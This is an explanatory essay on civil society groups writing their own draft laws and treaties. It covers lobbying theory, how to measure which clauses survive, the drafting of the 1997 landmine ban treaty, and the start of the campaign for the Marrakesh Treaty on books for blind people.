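# What happens when civil society writes its own technology laws and treaties

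## How outside groups draft laws, and how to tell what survives

Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups, unions and professional bodies. Usually a ministry or a legislator publishes a draft law, and these groups send in their objections. Sometimes a group writes the whole law and then looks for someone to pass it. The landmine ban of the 1990s, the best-known treaty that civil society campaigned for, is only a partial example, because the Austrian government drafted the text that became the treaty. Since then groups have drafted treaties on nuclear and autonomous weapons, data protection bills and, by 2026, laws on the safety of artificial intelligence, often with the affected companies opposed.

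A rival draft is a full bill or treaty text that civil society writes and offers in place of the official one, or before an official one exists. A comment leaves the wording to officials, and a proposed amendment supplies wording for only one part of someone else's text. A group that proposes an amendment has to accept the government's definitions, scope and enforcement scheme. A group that writes a rival draft chooses all of these, so it also has to settle details such as the start date and which agency collects the fines. A model bill is a ready-made text that a group offers to many legislatures at once, for each to adopt with local changes. A rival draft for a single American state becomes a model bill once the group starts sending it to other states.

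### Why a legislator would take it

An outside group can't introduce a bill, so it needs a legislator who will. In California, the organisation behind a bill is called the group sponsor, and the legislator who carries it is called the author, even if that legislator wrote none of it. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* (2015) describes a bill to loosen the state's limits on how many carbon allowances one company could hold. Ken Cooley, the assemblyman carrying it, told KQED that he was no energy expert and hadn't written it; a manufacturers' association had asked technical and legal experts for the language. Sponsors often write the talking points too, take the lead at hearings and lobby the other members. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger, 2022) found outside sponsors on 40% of the bills that California legislators introduced between 1993 and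 2014, and on over 60% of those that became law.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their goals but lack the time and expertise to pursue them, rather than try to change anyone's mind. They provide policy research, intelligence about how other members will react, and labour. This would explain two facts that don't fit familiar theories of lobbying. Legislators see groups without money, which they would have no reason to do if lobbying were a trade of campaign money for votes. Lobbyists also spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, although they should concentrate on the undecided if their aim is persuasion.

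The theory assumes that influencing policy takes work, that a legislator has limited time and staff, that she cares about several issues, that she cares about some more than others, and that the lobbyist is a specialist and she is not. A graph of the theory has progress on the group's issue on one axis and progress on all other issues on the other. The legislator's limited effort sets a budget line, and she picks the point on it that she likes best. Lobbying moves the line without changing her preferences.

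The effect of a group's help depends on the form it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator's office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on privacy. In a simple grant, a group writes a privacy speech she was going to give anyway, which saves ten hours. Her priorities haven't changed, so she puts two of those hours back into privacy and eight into her other causes, and most of the group's help goes to causes other than its own. In a matching grant, the group instead offers an hour of expert drafting for every hour her staff spend on privacy. The same 20 hours then produce twice the progress, and she may well move more hours to privacy, because each one now achieves more relative to an hour spent on her other causes. Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is closer to real lobbying, since only the legislator can supply the access, the contacts and the political capital.

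A finished bill is probably as large a subsidy as a small organisation can offer a legislator. But it is useless until a legislator spends her own time on it, so outside groups have reason to look for committed allies, preferably ones who chair the relevant committee. The account also explains how a charity with nothing to offer at election time can get access to legislators, because credible research is useful to an ally's office with or without a donation.

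Hall and Deardorff built the theory to fit patterns that other scholars had recorded, and they left its predictions for later work to test. Some evidence from California fits the theory. Kroeger found that legislators there carry fewer group bills as they gain experience, as one would expect if outside text fills a gap in expertise. *Legislative Capacity Limits Interest Group Influence*, a 2024 study by Kroeger, Alex Garlick and Paige Pellaton, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

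A subsidy can't win over opponents. In Hall and Deardorff's account, lobbyists turn to direct persuasion when a member's preference is weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. A contested technology bill can easily meet all three conditions when it matters most, and good drafting is not much help then. Companies can also supply text and labour, usually more than public interest groups can. Hall and Deardorff state explicitly that access for public interest groups doesn't mean those groups offset business, which dominates federal lobbying.

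### Where groups win or lose text

Once a group has found a carrier for its draft, it competes to supply the base text, the document that negotiators or legislators amend. Supplying this text is an advantage because every change needs someone to propose it and others to agree, so any provision that nobody contests stays in.

In the United States Senate, the committee chair chooses which text the committee will work from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024). The chair may choose the bill as introduced, an unintroduced draft, or an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the bill's entire text. Members then write their own amendments to the substitute. A group's bill can therefore leave committee with the same number and sponsor but none of its original wording. Staff often negotiate the substitute before the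 meeting to reduce the number of amendments, so a clause may be removed before anyone debates it in public. However, the committee can only recommend changes to a bill already before the Senate, and the original wording stands until the full chamber accepts them.

Treaty talks are harder to get into. According to the *MEA Negotiator's Handbook* (2007), a guide to environmental treaties between several countries, only member states make proposals and amendments. Campaigners generally sit as observers without a vote, and take part when the chair invites them unless a third of the states present object. So they need a friendly government in the way a Californian sponsor needs an author. The base text is often a chair's text, which the United Nations glossary entry *Chair's text* (InforMEA) defines as a proposal from the presiding officer to help a meeting reach consensus. Trellis' *‘Zero draft’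 lends shape to global plastics treaty* reported that the chair of the plastic pollution talks published a 31-page first draft for delegates to work from in the third session. Groups that get a clause into such a draft do most of their work before the session opens.

The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* describes how delegations then go through the draft, sometimes several times, and mark what they want changed. Any delegate may ask for a separate vote on one part of a proposal, so a single clause can be rejected on its own. But votes are very rare. Most environmental treaty bodies decide by consensus, and one firm objection can stop a text, which pulls the final bargaining towards what the least willing government will accept. According to the handbook, states that fail to get an obligation into the operative provisions sometimes try to place the same aim in the opening principles,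 where it may guide later interpretation without committing anyone to much.

In a legislature, the last round of bargaining tends to be private. The legislator who introduced the bill needs votes, the governor's or president's staff have conditions, companies have theirs, and the group may have to choose between a weaker clause and no law. If the bill passes, the governor or president signs or vetoes it. Enough countries must still ratify a signed treaty, and its text sets how many. In some American states, a group can bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative, a law that it proposes by petition and voters decide on directly.

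Even after a law is signed, the same legislature can amend or repeal it a year later, possibly before its main duties have begun. A higher level of government can also pre-empt it, which means including a rule in its own law that cancels or blocks lower-level laws on the same matter. In the United States, a company that loses in a state legislature can therefore lobby Congress to pre-empt the state law.

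### Counting what is left

Clause survival records whether a provision of a draft was kept, weakened or dropped in the adopted law, with a note if it returned in a later law. The test is legal effect, not wording. A clause with new phrasing and the same duty counts as kept, while one where "must" has become "may" counts as weakened, even if the rest of the sentence is identical. Enforcement clauses need the most careful reading. Many drafts include a private right of action, which lets individuals as well as officials sue those who break a law. If the adopted version lets only the attorney general sue, the clause counts as weakened, however similar the wording.

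Take an invented draft of ten clauses on the safety of AI developers.

| Clause | Group's draft | Adopted law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Definitions; which companies the law covers | Same | Kept |
| 3–5 | Publish a safety plan, test models, report accidents | Same | Kept |
| 6–8 | Protect whistleblowers, keep records, hire an outside auditor | Same | Kept |
| 9 | Fine of $20 million for a breach | No penalty | Dropped |
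| 10 | Start date | Same | Kept |

The law kept nine of the draft's ten clauses, or 90%, but it lost most of the draft's force by leaving out clause 9, which set a $20 million fine. If obeying costs a company $2 million a year and the regulator has a one in four chance of catching a company that doesn't, disobeying under the draft costs an average of $5 million, so obeying is cheaper. Under the adopted law, disobeying costs nothing, and a company that considers only the money saves $2 million by ignoring all nine clauses. Those clauses still have some value, because concern for reputation or lawsuits under other statutes might keep some companies in line.

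Counting the clauses that survive can also understate a group's influence. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) imagines a group that succeeds on only 20% of the issues, but those are all the ones it really cared about. A simple count would rate the group as weak, but Dür thinks it should be considered quite influential. Since there are no agreed weights for clauses, the sensible course is to report the count and separately list the clauses that matter most, chosen before looking at the outcome.

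### Whether the draft made the difference

It is harder to show that a draft caused a clause to appear in the law. Even if the two match word for word, both may have come from the same source. UNITAR, the United Nations' training institute, teaches delegates to build a first draft out of "agreed language", and the handbook notes that environmental treaties mostly take their dispute settlement clauses from standard wording in other treaties. A campaigner and a diplomat who copy the same older treaty will independently produce matching text. Professional polish is also weak evidence, at least in California, where the legislature's own lawyers unofficially draft bills for outside groups, according to KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*. Lawmakers may also have intended to adopt the clause anyway. Dür warns that a group with public opinion behind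 it can look more powerful than it is.

A missing clause doesn't prove that the group had no effect, because the group may have blocked something worse from the other side. Dür also points out that measuring influence by how close the final decision is to each party's position is unfair to parties with extreme positions, because it ignores how far they moved the result. This matters for rival drafts, which are often ambitious on purpose and could lose most of their clauses but still have moved the law a long way toward the group's position.

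Dür compares three ways of measuring influence: tracing a decision step by step, asking people which groups had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Tracing tends to underestimate influence, because missing documents can look like missing influence. Comparing outcomes tends to overestimate it, because a group may get what it wanted by coincidence. Clause survival, used on its own, has the same problem. Asking people mostly measures reputation. In European trade policy, Dür reports, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain about each other's power. Dür recommends combining methods, though their results can conflict and there is no rule for reconciling them.

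The most useful evidence that a rival draft influenced an official text is a set of dated versions showing that the group's wording came first. Shared wording that appears nowhere else, such as an odd definition, an unusual threshold or a copied mistake, makes the evidence much stronger. Software can search thousands of documents for matching wording, which researchers call text reuse, but matches in boilerplate are very weak evidence.

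Accounts from negotiators and legislators fill in what the documents leave out, but groups like to claim credit and decision-makers like to deny outside influence. KQED found no rule that required California's legislators to disclose a bill's sponsor. "Nobody wants to say that somebody outside [of the Legislature] wrote the bill," former assemblyman Roger Dickinson said in KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. A legislator's admission of outside influence is therefore stronger evidence than a campaigner's claim of it.

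Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, define influence on treaty talks as intentionally passing on information that changes what negotiators do. It is usually easy to show that a group passed on information, but showing that it changed anything requires a baseline. The closest thing to one is normally the last official text from before the group's draft arrived.

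## 1992–1997: The landmine ban and its two drafts

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive device that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Armies used to lay them mainly to guard their positions, but from the Vietnam War onwards poorly trained forces increasingly put them where civilians lived, as Rutherford explains in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). The mines remained after the wars ended. Rutherford puts the toll at more than 24,000 deaths a year, most of them civilian.

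In late 1991 Bobby Muller, who ran an American veterans' foundation, and Thomas Gebauer of the German charity Medico International decided to start a joint campaign to ban landmines. Muller hired an activist, Jody Williams, to organise it. In October 1992 their two organisations and four others, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). According to *Walking Together or Divided Agenda* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001), between 40 and 70 groups came to its first conference, in London in 1993, and more than 350 came to the one in Cambodia two years later. The campaign also had an ally in the United States Senate, Patrick Leahy, who got a moratorium on American mine exports into law in the same month that the ICBL formed, as John English describes in a history for UNODA (2019), the United Nations' disarmament office.

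The existing international law on mines, a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, restricted how armies used them. Governments met to revise it between September 1995 and May 1996, and campaigners arrived at the first session with 1.7 million signatures. *Towards Ottawa* (Naidoo and McMillin, 1997) lists several gains from the revision, which extended the rules to civil wars, banned mines that detectors can't find, and required mines dropped from a distance to destroy themselves. But the meeting worked by consensus, so a total ban had no chance, even though more than 40 states supported one by the end.

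Campaigners had two main complaints about the revised protocol. First, its new definition covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. A government could avoid the rules by saying that a mine built to both kill people and destroy tanks was primarily an anti-tank weapon. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch told the journalist Jim Wurst, for *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, that Britain had already reclassified one anti-personnel model as "a runway denial mine". Second, by spelling out when armies could use mines, the protocol made the weapon look legitimate. Better rules on use were unlikely to help much anyway, because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had studied 26 conflicts and found few cases where armies had used anti-personnel mines lawfully.

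### Canada's separate process

On the last day of the review, 3 May 1996, Canada announced a meeting for governments that wanted a ban. The organisers sent out a final declaration in advance. The 50 governments that could sign it came to Ottawa in October as participants, and 24 others came as observers. At the close, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them by inviting them all back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Williams recalls that even some supporters of a ban felt shut out.

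The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa process, took place outside the United Nations' disarmament bodies, where any member could have stopped them. The ICBL was wary at first. Canada belonged to NATO, whose leading members opposed a ban, and many campaigners feared that governments would take over the issue to weaken it. Trust grew as a small group of governments, including Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa, worked with the campaign week by week. Some governments also paid part of the campaign's costs.

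### Who wrote the treaty

Austria wrote the base text of the landmine treaty, although the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went to the ICBL and Williams. Austria first sketched a treaty in April 1996, while the old protocol was still under review, and its embassies circulated a full draft that November. Maresca (2009), in *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, identifies this draft as the basis of the final convention.

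The ICBL wrote a complete rival treaty. According to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998), the campaign dated the text January 1997 and sent it to governments as a free-standing document. This was about two months after Austria's draft, when governments were already preparing to discuss the Austrian text in Vienna. The ICBL's text takes up four pages of Handicap International's *An explosion every twenty minutes* (1997), the report of a campaign conference in Brussels. In Vienna that February, the ICBL also published its main demands: a ban on use, production, stockpiling and trade, rapid destruction of stockpiles, a duty to destroy mines already in the ground, and reporting on stockpiles and minefields. The comparison below uses those demands and the positions the campaign took in the talks, rather than the clauses of its draft.

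Wurst reported in 1997 that several elements from the ICBL's draft were in the Austrian text at the time, but he didn't list them. Any overlap might also come from a shared source, the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention. The ICBL draft's title matched the convention's except for the weapon named and the added word "transfer". Maslen and Herby (1998) point out in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that Austria's drafters also worked from the convention.

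The dates are more useful because Austria's first draft came before the ICBL's and can serve as the baseline. Austria issued a second draft in March 1997 and a third in May.

| Clause | First Austrian draft, November 1996 | Third Austrian draft, May 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mine "primarily designed" to be set off by a person | "Primarily" removed; some anti-vehicle mines exempt | As in the third draft, with small changes |
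| Stockpiles | Destroy within 1 year, or 2 with a deferral | 3 years | 4 years |
| Mines in the ground | Clear within 5 years, or 7 with an extension | 10 years in minefields; no fixed date elsewhere | 10 years everywhere; renewable extensions of up to 10 |
| Suspected breaches | Inspection at any state's request, screened by experts | Fact-finding mission, if member states authorise it | Fact-finding mission, if a majority votes for it |
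| Mine victims | Nothing | Nothing | Aid from states "in a position to do so" |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | 1 year's notice; no exit during a war | 6 months' notice; no exit during a war |

### The definition and its exemption

Austria's first draft copied the definition from the revised protocol, including the word "primarily". At the Vienna meeting in February 1997, the ICBL and the ICRC both called for the word's removal, and governments were about evenly split. Over the following weeks more governments came to support removing it, particularly those most active in the process, and Austria cut it from its March draft. The ICBL can fairly claim some credit, since it asked for a specific deletion and got it within a month. But the ICRC had asked for the same deletion, and it had access to defence ministries that campaigners lacked.

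The March draft also added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, a kind of booby trap that sets the mine off when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Such a device alone didn't make the mine an anti-personnel one. The wording came from a 1996 statement in which Germany and more than 20 other delegations explained what they meant by "primarily". Governments gave up that vague word but kept the specific exception they had wanted it for.

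The ICBL feared this would weaken the treaty, because a person can set off such a mine too. Goose called anti-tank mines "the functional equivalent" of the banned kind. Wurst thought many governments would have left the talks if the treaty had covered them. During the final talks in Oslo, several states argued that a device so sensitive that a touch detonates the mine doesn't count as an anti-handling device, so the mine is banned. The treaty refers to attempts to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine", which fits that reading but doesn't settle it.

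### Scope, training stocks and deadlines

Austria's first draft banned the use of mines on the grounds that they were excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Several governments objected because this implied that they had been breaking international law for years. The second draft dropped the reason and had states promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines. This made the ban easier to sign without weakening its legal force.

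Austria also cut an article stating that the treaty applied in both war and peace, reasoning that the word "never" already covered both. Colombia and the ICBL had hoped for a clause expressly binding everyone in a conflict, including rebel groups, but didn't get one. The adopted text requires each government to prevent and punish violations by people under its jurisdiction. Maslen and Herby note that this covers insurgents, "at least in theory".

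All the drafts let states keep some mines for training deminers. The ICBL wanted a tight numerical limit, and Italy had also asked for a more specific one, but the delegates in Oslo couldn't agree on a figure. They settled on "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and several said they took this to mean one or two thousand. No one objected, but that figure stayed out of the text, and some governments later announced that they would exceed it. Italy and Spain said they would keep 10,000 mines each, South Africa 5,000 and Britain 4,000, while Norway kept 50 and Hungary none.

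The deadlines grew longer because the first ones were unrealistic. Almost every government in Vienna thought one year was too short to destroy stockpiles. Clearing mines was even harder. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reported that as many as 3 million mines might remain in Mozambique, and that deminers had removed only 30,000 in five years. At that rate, clearing 3 million would take 500 years. A strict deadline would have put the worst-affected countries in breach almost from the start, and given them a reason not to join the treaty.

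Some governments wanted no timetable for clearance. Britain proposed an exception for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind. The ICRC suggested keeping the ten-year limit and letting states apply for more time, which would force them to account for their progress. The delegates adopted this and broadened the deadline to cover all mined areas, not only marked minefields. A state that needs longer has to explain why, and the other members vote on the request.

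### Inspections and monitoring

Austria's first draft would have allowed any state to demand an inspection of any site in a country it suspected of cheating. A board of experts would screen the request and could order the inspection within 24 hours. Walkling (1997) reports in *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* that no other part of the draft met stronger opposition, and that no delegate spoke up for verification. Maslen and Herby, who worked for the ICRC, describe a split between governments that saw the treaty as humanitarian and wanted little checking, and governments that wanted the detailed checks of a disarmament treaty.

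Germany hosted a separate meeting on verification in April. Velin (1997), in *Verification Issue Cleaves Landmine Ban Supporters*, explained that ordinary arms inspections suited mines badly because almost anyone can assemble a mine in a garage from harmless parts, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs special facilities and usually a state behind it. Canada argued that such searches would cost millions and preferred to encourage compliance. By May, the draft no longer contained the words "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection".

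The procedure that replaced them is slower. A state that suspects a violation first asks the accused government for an explanation, and that government has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can meet and vote to send a fact-finding mission, which must give at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to two weeks. The procedure was a compromise between Mexico, which had opposed verification, and Germany, which had insisted on something stronger than self-reporting.

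The campaign's published demands had asked for reporting rather than inspections, and the treaty requires governments to report every year on their stockpiles, their minefields and the mines they keep for training. The ICRC had wanted an independent body to investigate reports of use, but it advised governments not to hold up the ban over the issue. From 1999 the ICBL published the *Landmine Monitor*, its own annual check on every country's conduct.

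### Help for victims

The first three Austrian drafts contained no measures for people injured by mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*. The ICRC asked for such measures in its comments on the third draft. The ICBL then proposed adding social and economic reintegration, because survivors need more than surgery and an artificial limb. The treaty included both, and became the first multilateral arms control agreement to address the needs of a weapon's victims.

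Campaigners had unusually direct access to this part of the text. Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that at least four governments, those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands, put a campaign representative on their official delegation. Some of these representatives negotiated the article on cooperation and assistance on behalf of their governments. The clause was missing from three dated drafts and appeared after campaigners had asked for it, which is the best evidence in this case that they changed the treaty.

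The final text on helping victims was still weaker than the ICRC had wanted. The ICRC had proposed making this help a general obligation in Article 1. The delegates instead put it in Article 6 and limited it to states "in a position to do so", which makes the duty easy for a reluctant government to avoid.

Outside those delegations, campaigners needed a state to propose their wording. In one instance the ICRC, in consultation with the ICBL, had language ready, but no government formally proposed it. Even with a state's backing, a proposal could fail. Switzerland proposed requiring governments to prosecute any of their nationals who used mines or ordered their use, but the conference left this out. Maslen and Herby suspect that many negotiators, who came from disarmament work, weren't used to such clauses.

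### Oslo, September 1997

Norway opened the final negotiations in Oslo on 1 September, with 90 states taking part and 32 observing. Only governments that had endorsed the June Brussels declaration calling for a comprehensive ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority would decide whenever consensus failed. In a consensus body, the United States could have blocked any ban that didn't suit it, but in Oslo governments that wanted exceptions needed 60 votes to change the Austrian draft if all 90 participants voted. African governments made up about a third of the participants and wanted an immediate ban without exceptions. Velin judged that they could stop any concession by themselves.

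Delegates tabled at least 57 amendments, but the conference never voted. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, and his colleagues judged where the majority lay and moved on, which apparently worked because a vote was possible.

The United States had announced only on 18 August that it would take part, and it arrived with conditions. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, where they guard the line between North and South. It also wanted to keep about a million self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. Its delegates proposed counting anything placed "near" an anti-tank mine as an anti-handling device, which would have made the anti-personnel mines in these packs legal. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The United States also wanted to delay the treaty's entry into force.

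The Americans later dropped the Korean exception and asked for a nine-year delay before certain provisions applied to them. Some governments were tempted to agree, because an American signature would have given the treaty much more weight. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the demands. Canada's prime minister telephoned President Clinton late at night to suggest that the United States drop all its demands except a long delay, and the ICBL denounced the idea. Some campaigners booed Axworthy, whose invitation had started the process, when he arrived to speak.

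Most delegates thought Washington wanted too many concessions. Mine-affected countries wanted a clear rule. Others reasoned that China and Russia wouldn't sign any unambiguous ban, so weakening the text for Washington would gain one signatory at most. After a 24-hour postponement, the American delegation announced that it had failed to find support, RFE/RL (1997) reported on 17 September. The conference approved the draft the same day.

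Several other governments tried and failed to loosen the text. Some wanted to delete or weaken the article banning reservations, the formal opt-outs that a state can attach when it joins a treaty, but the article survived unchanged from Austria's first draft. The rules on withdrawal took longer to settle. In Vienna, some states had wanted no right to leave. The third draft required a year's notice, and the Oslo text cut this to six months, though a country at war when its notice expires cannot leave until the war ends.

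### Effects and withdrawals

In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it came into force on 1 March 1999. By 2019 it had 164 members, who had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Williams argues that the treaty still changed how major military powers behaved, and points to their export moratoriums, reduced stockpiles and avoidance of mines in combat. By her count, only two governments outside the treaty had used anti-personnel mines in recent years, although armed groups continued to use improvised ones. English concludes that the ban greatly reduced the number of victims. Both have a stake in the story, since Williams ran the campaign and English advised Axworthy. The figure for destroyed mines comes from the ICBL's own monitor, but it is much easier to check than a claim about changed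 attitudes. Later campaigns, including those against nuclear and autonomous weapons, took the Ottawa process as their model.

The treaty came under serious strain after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland and Poland had been among the states that asked in Oslo for more time to destroy their stockpiles.

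The longer notice period in Austria's third draft would have kept the five states in the treaty for only another six months. The draft also required a state to find that "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk, but a government next to Russia could easily have made that finding. Only the outright ban on withdrawal that some states wanted in Vienna would have made it unlawful for the five to leave, and it might well have deterred them from joining. Because Ukraine is at war, it can't complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. In 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for.

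### How far the case applies to AI

The campaign's main opponents were soldiers. Wurst described the Department of Defense as the only major obstacle to American membership. Campaigners therefore tried to show that mines had little military value, and found retired commanders who agreed. "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else," said General Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps. Mines were also cheap, so few manufacturers can have earned much from them. It would be much harder to persuade the companies that train the most capable AI models, or the governments that rely on those models, that they could easily do without them.

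Mines were an old weapon, and campaigners could point to thousands of survivors whose injuries nobody could dispute, whereas much of the proposed law on AI safety deals with accidents that haven't happened yet. But governments may give up a technology more readily before their armies or companies depend on it. The same review conference that refused to ban mines did ban blinding laser weapons, by consensus, when they existed only as prototypes.

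Inspection could be easier for AI than it was for mines, because training a leading model takes large data centres, which, like nuclear facilities, are harder to hide than a small workshop. But the absence of the major powers would matter far more for an AI treaty than it did for the mine ban. The ban could do a lot of good without them, because most of the badly mined countries joined and could stop laying mines and start clearing them. A negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred mines laid in breach of the treaty would hardly change the overall humanitarian situation, so slow enforcement was tolerable. A treaty on advanced AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers, and a single dangerous system could harm people in every country that had signed.

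### Clause by clause

The table below compares the treaty with the campaign's published demands and its positions in the talks. Austria's first draft already contained the general ban, the duties to destroy and clear mines, the reporting requirement and the prohibition on reservations, so "kept" in those rows is weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

| Clause | Campaign's position | Adopted treaty | Outcome |
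|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a mine | Remove "primarily" | Removed | Kept |
| Anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices | No exemption | Exempt | Dropped |
| General ban | No use, production, stockpiling or trade, and no exceptions for any state | Same | Kept |
| Rebel groups | Bind them expressly | Governments must punish violations | Weakened |
| Mines kept for training | Tight numerical limit | "Minimum number absolutely necessary" | Weakened |
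| Stockpiles | Rapid destruction | Within 4 years | Kept |
| Mines in the ground | Duty to destroy them | Within 10 years, with renewable extensions | Kept |
| Reporting | Details of stockpiles and minefields | Annual reports | Kept |
| Victims | Aid that includes social and economic reintegration | Aid from states "in a position to do so" | Kept |
| Reservations | None | None | Kept |

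## 1997–2017: Campaigners' draft treaties on nuclear weapons and books for blind people

The landmine campaign published its draft treaty two months after Austria had circulated one, and governments used Austria's as the basis for negotiations. Two other campaigns had a complete text ready before any government did. In 1997 groups of lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote a convention to abolish nuclear weapons. Governments never negotiated from it, and twenty years later they adopted a much shorter ban. In 2008 organisations of blind people and their allies wrote a treaty on access to books. Publishers and film studios fought it, but governments adopted much of it in 2013 as the Marrakesh Treaty.

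### The book famine

People who can't read ordinary print need books in another form, such as braille, large print, audio or a digital file that software can read aloud. They include blind people, people with dyslexia and people who can't hold a book. The World Blind Union, an international federation, estimated that only about 5% of printed material existed in any such form, and less in poorer countries, where most blind people live. Campaigners called this the "book famine". Dreyling and Hackett (2022), in *Success for People with Print Disabilities*, explain that conversion costs extra and the market is small, so publishers mostly left the work to libraries and charities.

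Turning a book into braille counts as copying it, so a charity needs either the publisher's permission, which can take months, or an exception in copyright law. In 2007 Judith Sullivan, a former British copyright official, studied these exceptions for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. She found that 57 countries had them and more than 130 did not.

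Even a good copyright exception for blind people applied only in the country that passed it, because copyright law is national. American law let approved charities give accessible copies only to readers in the United States. Out-Law (2009) reported that Spain had 102,000 accessible books and Argentina had 63,000, while voluntary organisations in Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Nicaragua and Uruguay had 8,517 between them. People in all seven countries speak Spanish, but the Spanish and Argentine libraries wouldn't share their books for fear of breaking the law. Charities in English-speaking countries made five separate braille masters and eight audio masters of the second Harry Potter novel. The World Blind Union estimated that sharing the files would have freed enough money for eleven more titles.

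### Writing the draft

Blind people's organisations first raised the problem at WIPO in 1977, with Brazil's support. In 1982 they got a set of model exceptions, but hardly any country used them. In July 2008 the World Blind Union and Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a small group that campaigns on access to knowledge, brought nineteen experts to Washington to work through a draft treaty. The experts included librarians, technologists, government negotiators and Sullivan.

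The draft under discussion allowed copying only if the publisher hadn't made an accessible version "reasonably available". According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Meeting on a WIPO Treaty for Blind, Visually Impaired and Other Reading Disabled Persons* (2008), many participants objected that this was stricter than the law in several countries, including the United States. A charity would have to search the market before converting each book. The final draft dropped the test for non-profit work but kept a version of it for companies, which in most cases would also have to notify and pay the publisher. Some participants expected publishers to strongly oppose any clause covering companies. Others wanted one because Google and Microsoft had already scanned whole libraries.

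The finished text, dated October 2008, had twenty articles. Its drafters marked several clauses as borrowed from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which made them harder for trade officials to call radical. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay submitted the entire draft to WIPO's copyright committee in May 2009. WIPO's *Proposal by Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay, Relating to Limitations and Exceptions* (2009) credits the draft to the World Blind Union on its cover.

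Wealthy countries avoided opposing the treaty openly. Dan Pescod, who ran the campaign for Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People, told Out-Law that these countries called discussion "premature" and preferred voluntary talks with publishers. Pescod also said the treaty had to secure copyright exceptions in every country, allow the transfer of accessible books between countries, and provide a remedy for digital locks that block reading software. He listed these goals four years before the outcome, so they are a fair standard for judging it.

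### What the industry objected to

Publishers argued that free copying would harm the new market for ebooks and that accessible files would leak to people who could read ordinary books. Every earlier WIPO copyright treaty had protected owners, and publishers also feared that a treaty for users could lead to others for libraries and schools, or even to a similar treaty on patents.

In *Comments of Motion Picture Association of America*, Attaway (2009) went through the draft clause by clause for the film studios and called it "vastly overbroad". The draft covered every kind of work, although its stated purpose was mainly to help people read. It let charities copy books already on sale in accessible form, extended to people with any disability that kept them from using a work, and cancelled private contracts that conflicted with the exception. Attaway also complained that it dealt with orphan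 works, whose owners nobody can find, in only two sentences. Some of this was fair criticism of the drafting, but the broader claim that copyright was no obstacle to access at all is hard to reconcile with the case of the Spanish libraries.

Like the studios, Microsoft, the record labels, National Public Radio, Columbia University and others opposed the draft. The World Blind Union answered their filings against it.

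### Four competing texts

In June 2010 three more proposals arrived. WIPO's *Comparative List of Proposals Related to Copyright Limitations and Exceptions* (2011) sets them beside the original.

| | World Blind Union draft | United States | European Union | African Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty | Recommendation | Recommendation | Treaty |
| Who benefits | Visually impaired people, and others whose disability requires an accessible format | People who can't read print | People who can't read print | All disabled people, plus schools, libraries and archives |
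| Sending copies abroad | Allowed | Paper braille freely; other formats through approved bodies | Only through approved bodies, sometimes with the owner's licence | Allowed |
| If an accessible version is on sale | Matters only for some commercial copying | Countries may block the exchange | No exception where the market is adequate | As in the World Blind Union draft |
| Digital locks | Right to break them when necessary | Nothing | Nothing | Right to break them when necessary |

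The American and European texts wouldn't have bound any government. Under the European one, the approved bodies needed the consent of both publishers and disabled readers, which almost gave publishers a veto. The African Group took over most of the World Blind Union's wording and extended it to education and research. That was a reasonable aim for countries short of textbooks, but publishers had predicted this expansion.

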